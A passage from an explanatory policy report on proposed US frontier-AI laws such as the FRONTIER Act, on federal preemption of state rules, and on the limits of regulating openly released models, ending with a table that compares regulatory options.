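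The bill lets the department raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that expands its reach, but it could also prove a mistake. If better skills and tools made models trained with 10²⁵ operations dangerous, the department could not extend the rules to their developers without a new law.

The bill's strongest power applies whatever the source of the danger. If a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it on new findings. If a public skill turned a hosted model into an effective weapon, an order could require the developer to restrict the model while it worked on a remedy. As under California's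 law, people could dispute whether the model had materially contributed to the harm.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The laws it would override include those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, so the bill leaves rules for things like hiring software mostly to them. As Khan warned about OpenAI's blueprint, if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, neither may be effective for a while. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work a single new office would have to do, from licensing assessors to reviewing reports, with all the required regulations due within 180 days.

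The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a narrower bill from June, would require developers of covered models to report certain dangerous activity within seven days of learning of it. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, giving particular weight to whether a model can engage in that activity. As with any capability threshold, the answer could depend on whether officials tested the model with or without tools.

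None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Like the AI AGENT Act, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans are company requests with no legal force.

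### Downloaded models and the choice between options

When someone runs an openly released model on their own hardware, no company hosts it, so no provider can monitor its use. Incident reporting also becomes unreliable because, as Khan notes, a developer can't observe what happens after it releases the weights. Even an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could only stop the developer from distributing the model further.

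Duties on the original developer can still work, but only before release. A developer that tested its model with the best available skills might decide to keep the weights private. If it released them, it could not reverse that decision if somebody wrote a better skill a year later. Duties on downstream developers still apply in law and may influence a company that sells a product based on an open model, but they are almost impossible to enforce against a person who adds capabilities without telling anyone.

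Rules on use, DNA screening and resilience don't depend on access to the model, so they deserve more attention than they get in proposals written mainly for five or ten large companies. They also become more important as open models with good skills become more capable. A government that sees a dangerous capability in hosted frontier models may have time to prepare before people can reproduce it at home, but good public skills shorten that time.

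Goemans and colleagues recommend a combination, but they see problems with it. They think rules for organisations could turn into box-ticking or protect established companies from competition, and that regulators would struggle to identify the important downstream developers among so many. They also write that nobody has yet studied the feasibility of cloud monitoring in depth. They accept that some obstacles may be insurmountable, but argue that governments should investigate the options before controls on models have visibly failed.

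Their case is strongest for measures that are useful even if additions matter less than they fear. Hospitals benefit from better security anyway, and developers learn something from testing their models with tools. Scanning every cloud customer's work is much harder to justify on the same uncertain evidence, because customers would lose privacy immediately.

| Alternative | Public skill on a hosted model | Private skill on a hosted model | Any skill on an openly released model, run privately |
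|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for large developers | Reaches it if the developer must look for and test popular skills | Reaches it only through the developer's monitoring of its own service | Affects only the decision to release |
| Testing with additions, a safety margin and later monitoring | The developer can test the skill and restrict the model | The margin may cover it, but nobody can test it in advance | The margin helps before release; no recall afterwards |
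| Duties on selected downstream developers | Applies if a selected company builds the skill into its product | Applies if the company is selected and complies | Applies to companies with products; hard to enforce against individuals |
| Identity checks and monitoring by providers | Can detect and block it | Can detect and block it, at a cost to privacy | Fails |
| Rules on harmful uses | Apply once someone discovers the use | Apply once someone discovers the use | Apply once someone discovers the use |
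| Screening of physical inputs | Works if the harm requires the input | Works if the harm requires the input | Works if the harm requires the input |
| Societal resilience | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
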